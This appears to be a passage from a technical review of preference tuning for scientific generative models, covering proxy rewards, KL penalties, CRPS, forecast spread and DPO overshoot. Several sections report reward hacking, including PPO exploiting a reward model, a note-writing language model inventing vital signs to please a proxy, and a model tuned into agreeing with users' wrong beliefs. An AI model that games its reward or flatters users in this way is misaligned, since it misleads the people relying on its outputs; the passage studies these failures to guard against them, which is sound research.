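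However, Rosetta's energy is itself a proxy, and Meng acknowledges that fast energy programs only approximate the real energies. Rosetta's energy also set the weights of the preference pairs, helped to label them, and measured the result, so the lower energy shows that training worked as designed but not that the proteins would be stable in a test tube. The confidence score also helped to build the dataset.

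Laboratory data provide a more independent test. On five sets of measured protein variants, the average rank correlation between the model's probabilities and the measurements was 0.62 before tuning, 0.67 after standard DPO and 0.72 with the energy weights. The improvement is encouraging, but the correlation measures how well the model ranks variants of known proteins, and nobody in the study made any of the new ones. PPO, trained on the same preferences through a reward model, lowered the correlation to 0.59. Its KL divergence grew rapidly after about 2,000 steps while the energies got worse, and Meng interprets this as exploitation of the reward model.

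### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, it didn't change the true reward a model reached at a given distance from its starting point. In their experiments, the penalty therefore worked like stopping early. It could keep a model from going past the point where the true reward peaked, but it didn't raise the peak. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

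A penalty for moving away from the reference model can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, some models get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the reference model.

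A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the proxy overrates an output by at least $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. Errors of 10,000 or more then occur once in 100 million outputs. A tuned model that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average reward by at least 100. Its KL divergence is

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.13 .$$

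If the 1% consists of outputs with errors of at least a million, the reward rises by at least 10,000 while the KL divergence is only 0.22. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the error, while the reward grows with the error itself, so for any fixed $\beta$, a large enough error raises the reward by more than the penalty. The other 99% of outputs are unchanged, so their true quality hasn't improved. With normally distributed errors, the probability of an error of size $x$ falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$, so the penalty grows with the square of the error and eventually outweighs the reward.

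The language reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, but physical calculations can go wrong on a different scale. In one of Prakash and colleagues' DFT checks, a six-atom structure ended with an energy of +17,000 electronvolts, although the program logged the relaxation as converged. They excluded it by hand. An automated reward would need a rule for such cases, especially if the error had the opposite sign.

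Prakash and colleagues also tested a KL penalty against a real exploit, the drift towards oxygen and fluorine compounds. With a penalty on the choice of elements, the share of structures containing fluorine still rose from 12% to 60%. Withholding the score on sparse hulls brought it down to 7%. They conclude that safeguards should be built into the reward. However, their evidence is one run with a small penalty weight of 0.005, and a stronger penalty might have slowed the drift. The final model used both safeguards, with a weight of 0.05 on the choice of elements.

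### Limits on the reward and refusals to score

A bounded reward prevents one huge error from dominating. If the reward's error can't exceed $B$, tuning can multiply the odds of an overrated output by at most $e^{B/\beta}$. Meng's weights have an upper limit for a similar reason. When they instead grew in proportion to the energy gap, the generated structures deviated from the intended folds by 1.45 ångströms rather than 1.28.

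The crystal experiments show that it matters where a limit is set, not only that there is one. GRPO already bounds every advantage by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of 16, the size Prakash and colleagues used, no advantage can exceed about 4. This didn't prevent the lithium–oxygen exploit, because the structure with the most exaggerated stability still ranked first in its group. Setting a limit on the stability score at the hull worked because a structure that UMA placed far below the hull then scored the same as one on it. As a further precaution, the final reward gives the lowest score to any structure more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom below the hull, on the grounds that such a value is more likely to be a UMA error than a discovery.

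Refusing to score doubtful outputs is harder to get right. Leaving them out of the comparison, as Prakash and colleagues first did, lets the model avoid penalties by producing more of them. Giving them all the lowest reward prevents this but also discourages the model from exploring poorly charted chemistry, where new compounds are most likely to be. In their experiments, the blanket penalty led to 841 successes, while leaving doubtful outputs unscored and penalizing only single elements led to 1,138. Part of that difference comes from successes on sparse hulls. On well-referenced hulls alone, the totals are about 810 and 870, so the narrower penalty still did slightly better.

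### Independent evaluators

Evaluating a tuned model with the score that trained it is circular, as in Park and colleagues' EGFR test and Huang and Zhang's docking scores. A different evaluator helps only to the extent that its errors are different. Suppose quality and error have equal variances, and tuning raises the proxy score by 2, of which 1 is real. If a second evaluator has errors of the same size that correlate with the proxy's at a level $c$, it will on average report a gain of

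$$1 + c .$$

An evaluator with unrelated errors measures the true gain of 1. If its errors have a correlation of 0.8, it measures a gain of 1.8, which appears to confirm nearly all of the false improvement.

Checking a result with a more accurate method can miss an error that both methods share. On sparse hulls, DFT agreed with UMA for 19 of 21 structures. But the DFT hull lacks the same competing compounds as the UMA hull, so the agreement confirms the energies but not the crystals' stability. Prakash and colleagues recommend that benchmark results include the number of reference compounds supporting each claim, and that researchers calculate the energies of the missing competing compounds for any promising candidate.

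### Choosing which outputs to check

Expensive measurements can be more useful before tuning than after it if the team uses them to correct the proxy. Choosing what to measure is hard because a random sample from the fitted model will rarely include the outputs that the proxy overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes *envelope sampling*, which looks for these outputs among those that tuning would steer the model toward.

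The method assumes that the true reward lies within some fixed distance of the proxy. The envelope is the distribution obtained by taking the highest probability a tuned model could give each output under any reward within that distance, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to one. In practice, the team first tunes a trial model on the uncorrected proxy. It then samples outputs from this model and keeps each with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. Experts label the kept outputs, the team corrects the proxy, and the real tuning starts again from the fitted model.

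Envelope sampling can require far fewer labels than sampling from the fitted model. Suppose the proxy overrates $K$ kinds of bad output, which together make up a fraction $\epsilon$ of the fitted model's output. Finding them all takes on the order of $K \log K$ labels with envelope sampling and $(K \log K)/\epsilon$ with samples from the fitted model.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a language model that writes clinical notes. The proxy, another language model, rewarded complete notes, and after tuning on it the note-writing model produced notes with made-up vital signs, such as blood pressure readings. They corrected the proxy's instructions using eight labelled notes and then tuned the note-writing model.

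| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Proxy corrected with notes from the fitted model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Proxy corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The quality ratings came from a stronger language model instead of physicians, so this evaluation also relies on a proxy. A second experiment used trivia questions with exact answers. The model answered after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the proxy rewarded agreement with the user. Tuning on that proxy raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the fitted model's answers, but it was 2.1% with 256 envelope samples.

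Neither experiment involved a physical model. For a crystal generator, the equivalent would be to tune a trial copy on UMA's energies, run DFT on samples from it, and retrain or adjust UMA before the real tuning. This could have exposed the lithium–oxygen problem early, or at least the part caused by UMA's errors. It would not have exposed the repacked elements, because UMA's energies for them were roughly right and the mistake was counting them as new materials.

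## Drift and loss of spread

Even when a reward measures exactly what a team wants, the model can lose ability on tasks and inputs that the tuning didn't cover, and its outputs for the same input can become too alike. Tests on tasks outside the tuning reveal the lost ability. Detecting the lost variety requires drawing many outputs for the same input and comparing them with what really happened.

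### Over-specialization in biological models

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models to find out which training stage makes such models over-specialized. Each model connects a small language model to a frozen foundation model for DNA, RNA or proteins, and answers questions in words. The DNA models trace how a genetic variant leads to disease, the RNA models pick the best drug target from five genes, and the protein models predict what a protein does.

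Training had up to three stages. Some models were first pretrained further on general biology texts. The fitting stage was supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, and the preference stage that followed was GRPO with a reward for success at the task. The team changed one factor at a time and tested each model on familiar and unfamiliar biology. The unfamiliar tests used molecular networks, a liver cancer and two species missing from the training data.

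Long supervised training caused the over-specialization. For the smaller DNA model, accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 0.68 after one pass through the data to 0.90 after 16. On unfamiliar networks, it peaked at about 0.73 after two to four passes and fell back to 0.68 after 32. In the RNA experiments, the fall from the peak was about 18 percentage points. Adding new examples was safer than repeating old ones. With a single pass, increasing the number of protein examples from 4,000 to 20,000 raised the smaller model's score on unfamiliar species from 0.11 to 0.22, with no later decline.

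Reinforcement learning improved both kinds of score. Accuracy on unfamiliar DNA networks rose by about 0.05, and the larger protein model gained about 0.08 on unfamiliar species. Most of the improvement came in the first few passes. With eight passes in total, one to three supervised passes followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results on unfamiliar biology. On DNA, this mixture reached about 0.78, while eight supervised passes reached 0.71 with one language model and 0.68 with another. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixture. A pass of reinforcement learning takes more computing than a supervised pass, so these schedules didn't use equal amounts of computing.

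The stages also differed in how many parameters they needed to change. The team trained small add-on matrices instead of the whole language model. Larger matrices improved supervised training, but in reinforcement learning, going beyond a modest size helped little and sometimes lowered scores on unfamiliar biology.

In these experiments, the preference stage partly repaired damage from the fitting stage. The reward measured success at the task directly, so the result may not hold when the reward is only a proxy for success. The unfamiliar tests contained the same kinds of questions about new biology, so they don't measure whether the models kept unrelated abilities.

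### Why online training forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured unrelated abilities directly. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some models by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models did better on old tasks. Their scores on those tasks hardly changed, while the supervised models' scores fell further as they improved at the new task.

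A small example shows a possible reason. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and a model gives answer A 30% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Pass/fail reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and can keep A and B in their original proportions, at 75% and 25%. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses B moves the model to 100% B. Both models are now always right, but their KL divergences from the original are

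$$\log\frac{1}{0.4} \approx 0.92 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.30 .$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the fully accurate model closest to the original. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images of digits, and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the parameters predicted forgetting much less well.

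Methods other than reinforcement learning can also protect against forgetting. In the toy experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, training only on correct answers freshly sampled from the model preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that here used answers from outside sources, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, which is a reason for caution about using DPO on fixed laboratory data.

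The finding needs testing on scientific models. The chemistry task involved answering questions, not generating molecules, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the link between KL divergence and forgetting is unknown in more diverse generative domains. The effect may also be weaker when the correct answer is a single number, because the protection comes from having several equally good answers. A molecule generator has many such answers, but when Prakash and colleagues tuned their crystal generator on fresh samples, its share of valid structures still fell sharply.

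### Why scoring one output at a time favours the average

Loss of spread has a simpler cause. Let the true outcome $y$ have mean $m$ for a given input, and let the model draw a forecast $s$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $V$. The draw can't depend on the unknown outcome, so if the reward is minus the squared error, its average is

$$-\mathbb{E}[(y-s)^2] = -\mathrm{Var}(y) - (\mu-m)^2 - V .$$

Tuning can't change the first term. The second is best when $\mu = m$, and the third when $V = 0$. The model with the highest reward therefore always predicts the conditional mean, which regression already gave.

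Suppose the outcome is 6 or 10 with equal chance.

| Forecast | Reward if the truth is 6 | Reward if the truth is 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Always 10 | −16 | 0 | −8 |
| 6 or 10 with equal chance | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The last model is a perfect sampler, but it scores worse than one that always predicts 8, an impossible outcome. A KL penalty only limits the damage. If the fitted model draws 8 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between 6 and 10, the optimum with $\beta = 1$ raises the share of 8s to 36%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ to 97%. The same effect shrank the standard deviation in the earlier one-number example.

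If the closer forecast wins each preference pair, 8 and 10 each win half of their comparisons in this example, so the labels don't favour either. In general, the lower of two forecasts wins whenever the truth falls below their midpoint. The median outcome therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with any other value. When outcomes cluster around the middle, as in a normal distribution, preference pairs also pull the model towards a single central forecast.

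Rewards other than distance from the truth can also favour repeating a single forecast. *AlignPre* (Yu, Lin and Li, 2026) proves this for a score based on missed rain and false alarms. A model's average score over its samples can't be better than the score of the best single forecast, so repeating that forecast is always optimal. The same argument applies to any reward that scores each forecast separately, including FitzRoy's. Sener and colleagues designed the preference stage to concentrate probability on skilful forecasts, so they intended some narrowing.

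### A score that rewards differences

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), the basis of the earlier comparison between GenCast and WeatherCraft, avoids this collapse by scoring the distribution instead of one forecast. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent samples from the model, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| ,$$

and lower is better. The second term rewards differences between samples.

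In the same example, let a model predict 10 with probability $p$ and 6 otherwise. The average distance from the truth is 2, whatever $p$ is. Two samples differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and when they differ, the gap is 4. The expected score is therefore

$$2 - 4p(1-p) .$$

It is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1. Always predicting 6, 8 or 10 gives a score of 2. The same holds for any distribution. If $F(z)$ is the model's probability of a value up to $z$, and $G(z)$ is the true probability, the expected CRPS is

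$$\int \big(F(z)-G(z)\big)^2\,dz + \int G(z)\big(1-G(z)\big)\,dz ,$$

which is lowest when the two distributions match.

*Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) tested the second term on Lorenz '96, a small chaotic system that researchers use as a stand-in for the atmosphere. Giving the term less weight made the ensembles narrower.

CRPS belongs to a group of samples, whereas GRPO needs a reward for each one. Differentiating the formula with respect to a sample's probability gives a suitable reward:

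$$r_i = -|x_i-y| + \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}|x_i-x_j| .$$

Suppose nearly all the samples in a large group are 8. A sample of 8 then scores about −2 on average over the two outcomes, while an occasional 6 or 10 scores about 0, so tuning restores the lost variety. If the group is split evenly between 6 and 10, all three values score about 0, so tuning does not push the model toward any of them.

Two published examples skip the ranking step. In a separate version of WeatherCraft's tuning, Li and colleagues generate two independent forecasts, calculate the CRPS on the last day and differentiate the score directly. Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) do something similar with GenCast in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*.

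### When less variation is an improvement

A tuned model can look more reliable than it is because its forecasts vary less from one random seed to the next. The smaller spread is an improvement only if the system is predictable enough to justify it. For example, a model might predict either 6 or 10 before tuning and always 8 afterward. Tuning has removed noise if the true value is always 8, but if the true value is either 6 or 10, the model now always predicts a value that never occurs.

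The regular vortices behind a cylinder in a steady flow are fairly predictable, so forecasts of them should mostly agree. But in a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow. An error of 0.01 that doubles every day exceeds 1 after a week, so forecasts for that day should differ by a similar amount. Lower variance between seeds can therefore be judged an improvement only after comparing it with the forecast error.

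The *spread-skill ratio* makes that comparison. For $M$ forecasts from the same input, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\times\frac{\text{standard deviation of the forecasts}}{\text{RMSE of their average}} .$$

The averages are taken over many cases, with squares averaged before taking the root. The first factor, which *Probabilistic Retrofitting of Learned Simulators* (2026) also uses, corrects for the extra error of averaging only a few samples. Without this correction, eight samples from a perfect sampler would give a ratio of about 0.94. *Training-Free Bayesian Filtering with Generative Emulators* (2026) explains that a ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence and one above 1 underconfidence. In the 6-or-10 example, the perfect sampler has a ratio of 1 and the model that always predicts 8 has a ratio of 0.

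A model can have an overall ratio of 1 between spread and error even when its spread is wrong. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on stormy days, and the two are equally common. A model that uses 2.24 every day gets an overall ratio of 1, but its spread is too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) uses a finer test, which sorts forecasts into groups by their spread and compares spread with error in each group.

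A *rank histogram* checks the shape of the distribution by counting how often the truth falls in each of the $M+1$ possible positions among the $M$ sorted forecasts for a case. With perfect samples, each position is equally likely, so with nine forecasts the truth should fall outside their range in 20% of cases. If it falls at the ends more often, the histogram has a U shape and the forecasts are too narrow or biased. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are mostly too high or too low. Opposite biases can cancel, so a flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are calibrated.

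These tests usually treat each place separately, as does CRPS. In the two-town example, a model could give each town an independent 50% chance of the storm. Each town's forecast would pass, but half of the samples would put the storm over both towns or neither. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in a diffusion model of Lorenz '96. The model had more skill by CRPS than by the variogram score, which compares differences between locations, and more training data didn't close the gap. A team that tunes on CRPS should therefore also check whole maps.

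### The spread of tuned forecasters

Jacq and colleagues first trained a compressed copy of GenCast that needs 8 network evaluations per 12-hour step instead of 59. They then tuned the copy to lower the CRPS of its 12-hour forecasts, with penalties for moving away from its untuned version. The table compares each version with the original GenCast over forecasts of up to 7.5 days.

| Version | Average CRPS improvement | Share of variables and forecast times improved |
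|---|---|---|
| Compressed only | 0.82% | 75.0% |
| Tuned on noisy real data | 1.11% | 89.2% |
| Tuned on noisy copies of its own samples | 1.51% | 93.0% |

Tuning also improved the compressed model's spread-skill ratio, which generally matched or beat GenCast's except for humidity. The version tuned on its own samples had a better CRPS but a slightly worse ratio than the one tuned on real data, so a better CRPS doesn't always come with a better ratio. The tuned versions had 300,000 more training steps than the compressed model, so the reward may not explain the whole gain. But the advantage over GenCast grew in longer forecasts, which were not used to compute the reward. Reward hacking seems unlikely to explain that growth.

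Fine-tuning with CRPS doesn't guarantee the right spread. In *Otter Weather* (2026), a weather model fine-tuned with CRPS was still overconfident for some variables. A version trained with CRPS from the start had a spread-skill ratio closer to 1 for most of them.

Yu and colleagues instead tuned *AlignPre*, a flow-matching model for rain radar, on an event score. The tuning stage differentiates a smooth version of the score, which penalizes misses and false alarms. This isn't a ranking method, but it also rewards narrower forecasts. When the tuning had no penalty for moving away from the reference model, event scores improved, but the forecasts' spread and their detail at scales below 96 km fell sharply. Adding the penalty preserved most of both, and event scores still improved.

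Even then, CRPS got slightly worse:

| Dataset | Fitted model | With guidance | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEVIR, 1 hour | 4.906 | 5.166 | 5.355 |
| SEVIR, 100 minutes | 5.935 | 6.213 | 6.285 |
| Guangdong, 3 hours | 2.661 | 2.727 | 2.763 |

Guidance here means classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the input's influence during sampling. Guidance accounts for more than half of the increase on every dataset, so comparing only the fitted and tuned models would overstate the effect of tuning.

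Yu and colleagues also applied SynCast's two-stage preference method to other rain models and found that the preferred forecast in each pair was often smooth and close to the average. A measure of how different the forecast maps look from real ones rose from 0.158 to 0.259 on one model and from 0.158 to 0.215 on another. These results come from a competing team's rerun, but they fit SynCast's design, which adds the average of the samples to the list of candidates.

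### Penalties that protect the spread, and some that don't

The usual KL penalty only weakly discourages the tuned model from dropping possible outcomes. If the reference model draws 6 and 10 equally often and the tuned model always draws 6, the divergence is only $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.07 is enough to outweigh the penalty for losing half of the outcomes. The divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, would be infinite. That direction also best predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*, though the usual direction was nearly as good in the toy experiment.

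A supervised anchor can protect the spread if it uses likelihood, as FitzRoy's does. If a model gives the outcome 10 a probability of only 1%, it has a loss of $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, each time 10 happens, so the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies.

Penalizing squared distance from the reference model's outputs is riskier. Jacq and colleagues point out that it can reduce diversity, because the expected distance includes the variance of the tuned model. Suppose the reference and tuned models each independently draw 6 or 10 with equal probability. Their average squared distance is 8, even though their distributions are identical. If the tuned model always predicts 8 instead, the distance falls to 4, so the penalty favors the loss of diversity it is meant to prevent. *AlignPre* avoids this by comparing the two models' outputs from the same partly denoised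 sample. If the tuned model hasn't changed, the outputs are identical and the penalty is zero.

### Repeated rounds on a model's own outputs

Small losses of variety can add up when a team repeatedly samples from a model and trains it on the results. Suppose a model draws 10 with probability $p$ and 6 otherwise, and the team refits it to $N$ of its own samples. The variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and after one round its expected value is

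$$p(1-p)\left(1-\frac1N\right).$$

After ten rounds, an average of 82% of the variance remains with 50 samples per round, and 6% remains with four. This calculation includes no reward, so the loss comes from chance alone. Real models share parameters between inputs, which should average out some of this noise, but choosing winners also tends to reduce the spread.

Wu, Li and Liu's *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found such a decline in language models. They trained three models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, drew 50 answers per problem and used those answers for another round of training. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, some used DPO on correct and incorrect answers, and others alternated between the two. Accuracy generally rose for the first four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. On one set of school mathematics problems,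 a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.9%. But the answers became less varied, and the models got worse at unfamiliar kinds of problems. Wu and colleagues call this "self-improvement reversal".

Later results suggest that models don't have to lose general ability. Fesser and colleagues ran GRPO for up to 16 passes, and the model still did better on unfamiliar biology than at the start. In the chemistry test by Shenfeld and colleagues, training on the model's own correct answers did little harm to unrelated skills. That method is close to Wu and colleagues' repeated supervised training, but it draws fresh samples throughout instead of in a few large rounds. Neither result shows what happens to variety, because both teams measured accuracy, and a model can be accurate while giving nearly the same answer every time.

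The measured effects vary among generators of molecules and crystals. Huang and Zhang's drug molecules kept almost all their diversity, while most of the crystals in Prakash and colleagues' formation-energy run ended up containing fluorine. The creativity term in Prakash and colleagues' final reward plays a role similar to the second term of CRPS, but it has no true distribution to match, so the team has to decide how much variety is enough.

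## Loss of numerical accuracy

A preference stage can make a model's numbers less accurate even when every label is correct and the reward measures accuracy. A label doesn't record how far either output is from the truth, so training can move a prediction toward the true value and then continue past it.

### A direction without a distance

Suppose a model predicts one number with a normal distribution whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is fixed, so that training can move only the mean $\mu$. This is what a squared-error regressor becomes if one treats its output as the centre of a Gaussian. Let the reference model have mean $\mu_0$. The log-probability of a prediction $y$ is $-(y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, so training has changed it by

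$$h(y) = \frac{(y-\mu_0)^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

DPO compares this quantity for the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. In the difference, everything except one product cancels, and the loss becomes

$$-\log \,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\beta\,(\mu-\mu_0)(y_w-y_l)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The truth doesn't appear in this formula. It only determines which of the two predictions counts as $y_w$.

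In the earlier example, the reference model has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is 10. If we draw many pairs from this model and always prefer the prediction closer to the true value, the higher prediction wins whenever the pair's midpoint is below 10. Midpoints have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so this happens in 99.8% of pairs. The loss on those pairs keeps falling as $\mu$ rises, without limit, while the loss on the other 0.2% increases. With $\beta = 1$, the average loss is lowest at $\mu \approx 21.2$. The average squared error is then about 126, compared with 5 before tuning.

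The distance moved is inversely proportional to $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, the loss is lowest at a mean of about 140.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one output always beats another, DPO's best solution gives the loser zero probability, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. Small datasets can create the same situation by chance, since an output that would win 80% of comparisons in the long run wins three out of three about half the time. They suggest that a separate reward model partly protects against this, because in practice it underfits such labels and keeps the rewards finite.

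The one-number model exaggerates the danger in one respect. Tuning changes its log-probabilities linearly in $y$, so it can't learn that 10 is better than both 8 and 12. A flexible generator could learn this if the pairs included enough predictions above 10. But the reference model rarely produces any, so the generator has to extrapolate from pairs in which the higher prediction was nearly always better. None of the scientific studies discussed here measured how much this extrapolation makes their models overshoot.

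### Limiting the overshoot

The simplest protection is to stop tuning early. On its way from 8 to 21.2, the mean passes through 10, where the slope of the loss is still 15% of its initial value. A team therefore can't tell from the preference loss that it should stop there, and has to track the error against ground truth on separate data. Li and colleagues do something similar in the version of WeatherCraft that they tune directly on CRPS, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest CRPS on validation data at each stage.

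Drawing fresh pairs from the current model helps more. If the model's mean has moved to 12, most of these pairs favour the lower prediction, so training lowers the mean. With pairs redrawn throughout training, the mean in the example settles at about 9.2 for $\beta = 1$ and 9.9 for $\beta = 0.1$. The comparison with the reference model keeps it slightly below 10.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a bounded target instead, in a method called IPO (identity preference optimization). It replaces the DPO loss with

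$$\left(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 .$$

*Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) notes that DPO can keep lowering its loss by driving the ratio of the two probabilities towards infinity, whereas IPO's gradient vanishes once the pair reaches its margin. In a small synthetic test that Winata and colleagues summarize, DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

IPO limits how far the model moves, but the limit is a gap in log-probability and has nothing to do with the distance to the truth. A graded label can supply that distance. If the reward $r$ is minus the squared error, one can ask the gap $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ to equal $(r_w - r_l)/\beta$. In the example, the best mean is then

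$$\mu = \mu_0 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{\beta}\,(\text{truth} - \mu_0),$$

so the movement is proportional to the error that needs correcting.

The table shows where each loss is lowest for four true values, with pairs drawn once from the reference model. In the last three columns, $\beta$ is chosen to give the right answer when the true value is 10.

| Truth | Pairs won by the higher prediction | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=6.6$ | IPO, $\beta=0.14$ | Graded labels, $\beta=2$ |
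|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 76% | 8.7 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 92% | 9.9 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 9 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 99.999% | 201 | 37 | 10.0 | 11 |

A real model uses one $\beta$ for all inputs, but its errors differ between inputs. No single value works for DPO, because the correction grows far faster than the error. IPO makes nearly the same correction for a truth of 10 as for 11. Graded labels work in all four rows, but they also need the right $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, every correction would be twice as large as it should be.

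Several published methods use the size of the gap. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* sets a margin for each pair based on the strength of the preference. Meng's protein method gives more weight to pairs with large energy gaps. This protects less well against overshooting, because there is still no point at which training stops pushing a heavily weighted pair further apart.

### When the preferred output gets worse too

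Diffusion and flow models have a related fault, since their DPO loss can fall while both reconstruction errors rise. Suppose both errors start at 1.0, and training raises the winner's to 1.2 and the loser's to 1.6. The difference between the two improvements is

$$(1.0-1.2) - (1.0-1.6) = 0.4 .$$

With a scale factor $B$ of 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51 even though the model reproduces the preferred output less accurately than before.

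In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Its errors on preferred and rejected images both tended to rise, while the gap between them widened. In longer runs, two automatic quality scores rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and the images became oversaturated.

The cause is that winner and loser share parameters. Let $a$ be the gradient of the winner's error and $b$ the gradient of the loser's. A small step that lowers the first error and raises the second, with weight $\lambda$ on the loser, changes the winner's error in proportion to

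$$-\big(\|a\|^2 - \lambda\, a\cdot b\big).$$

If $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (2,1)$, then $\|a\|^2 = 1$ and $a \cdot b = 2$. Plain DPO has $\lambda = 1$, so the winner's error rises. It stops rising if $\lambda$ is at most 0.5. Fu and colleagues therefore reduce the loser's weight to

$$\lambda = (1-s)\,\frac{\|a\|^2}{a\cdot b},$$

with an upper limit of 1, and leave it at 1 if $a\cdot b$ is zero or negative. The constant $s$ is a safety margin. To save computation, they use gradients with respect to the model's outputs instead of its parameters. This adds almost nothing to the training time, whereas the exact version takes about 70% longer for nearly identical scores.

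The table gives scores from ImageReward, a network that predicts human ratings of images, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.62 | 1.03 |

On the smaller model, the safeguard helps a great deal, but supervised fine-tuning scores slightly higher. Fu and colleagues set $s$ to 0.9 for this model, which leaves the loser with a tenth of the permitted weight, so their method is close to supervised training on the winners. On SDXL, supervised fine-tuning lowers the score, and the safeguard adds little to ordinary DPO. These scores measure how attractive the images are and how well they match the prompt. Nobody has yet shown with similar tests that the safeguard preserves bond lengths or rainfall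 amounts.

### Where the lost probability goes

Researchers had already found the equivalent in language models. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes *likelihood displacement*, in which the probability of the preferred answer falls while the preference loss keeps falling. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, but the probability can also move to much worse answers, even ones with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers dropped on test data as well as during training.

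When a model generates text, probability can shift from one good answer to many others without harm, because a paraphrase of a good answer is usually also good. A forecast temperature or an atom's position has few acceptable alternatives, and they are all close to the true value.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive when the winner's probability falls. If $a$ and $b$ are now the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, one DPO step changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to $\|a\|^2 - a\cdot b$. The winner's probability falls when this expression is negative, which is the same condition as for diffusion models. This happens when the two outputs are so similar that lowering the loser's probability also lowers the winner's, and the loser's gradient is larger.

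They also state that the winner always gains probability relative to the loser. Their formula supports this for the log-probabilities, whose gap grows in proportion to $\|a-b\|^2$, but not for the probabilities themselves. Suppose the winner has a probability of 45% and the loser 5%, and their gradients point the same way with lengths 1 and 2, respectively. The log-probabilities then change in proportion to −1 and −2. Since the winner started with nine times as much probability, it loses 4.5 times as much as the loser does, and the probability lost by both goes to outputs outside the pair.

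In one experiment, a small language model generated 500 answers to $11 \times 12$. Five correct answers served as winners and five wrong ones as losers. The model's single most likely answer was in neither group. DPO made the winners more likely and the losers less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. A preference stage for crystals could likewise increase the probability of a structure that the generator already favours and that no pair includes.

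Jian and colleagues propose a two-level optimization as a remedy. The lower level is supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the model fitted to good answers. The upper level is DPO plus a penalty whenever the loser's gradient is longer than the winner's. If the winner's gradient is longer, $\|a\|^2$ exceeds $a \cdot b$, so the winner's probability rises. They report better results than standard DPO on reasoning and summarization, but they tested only language models.

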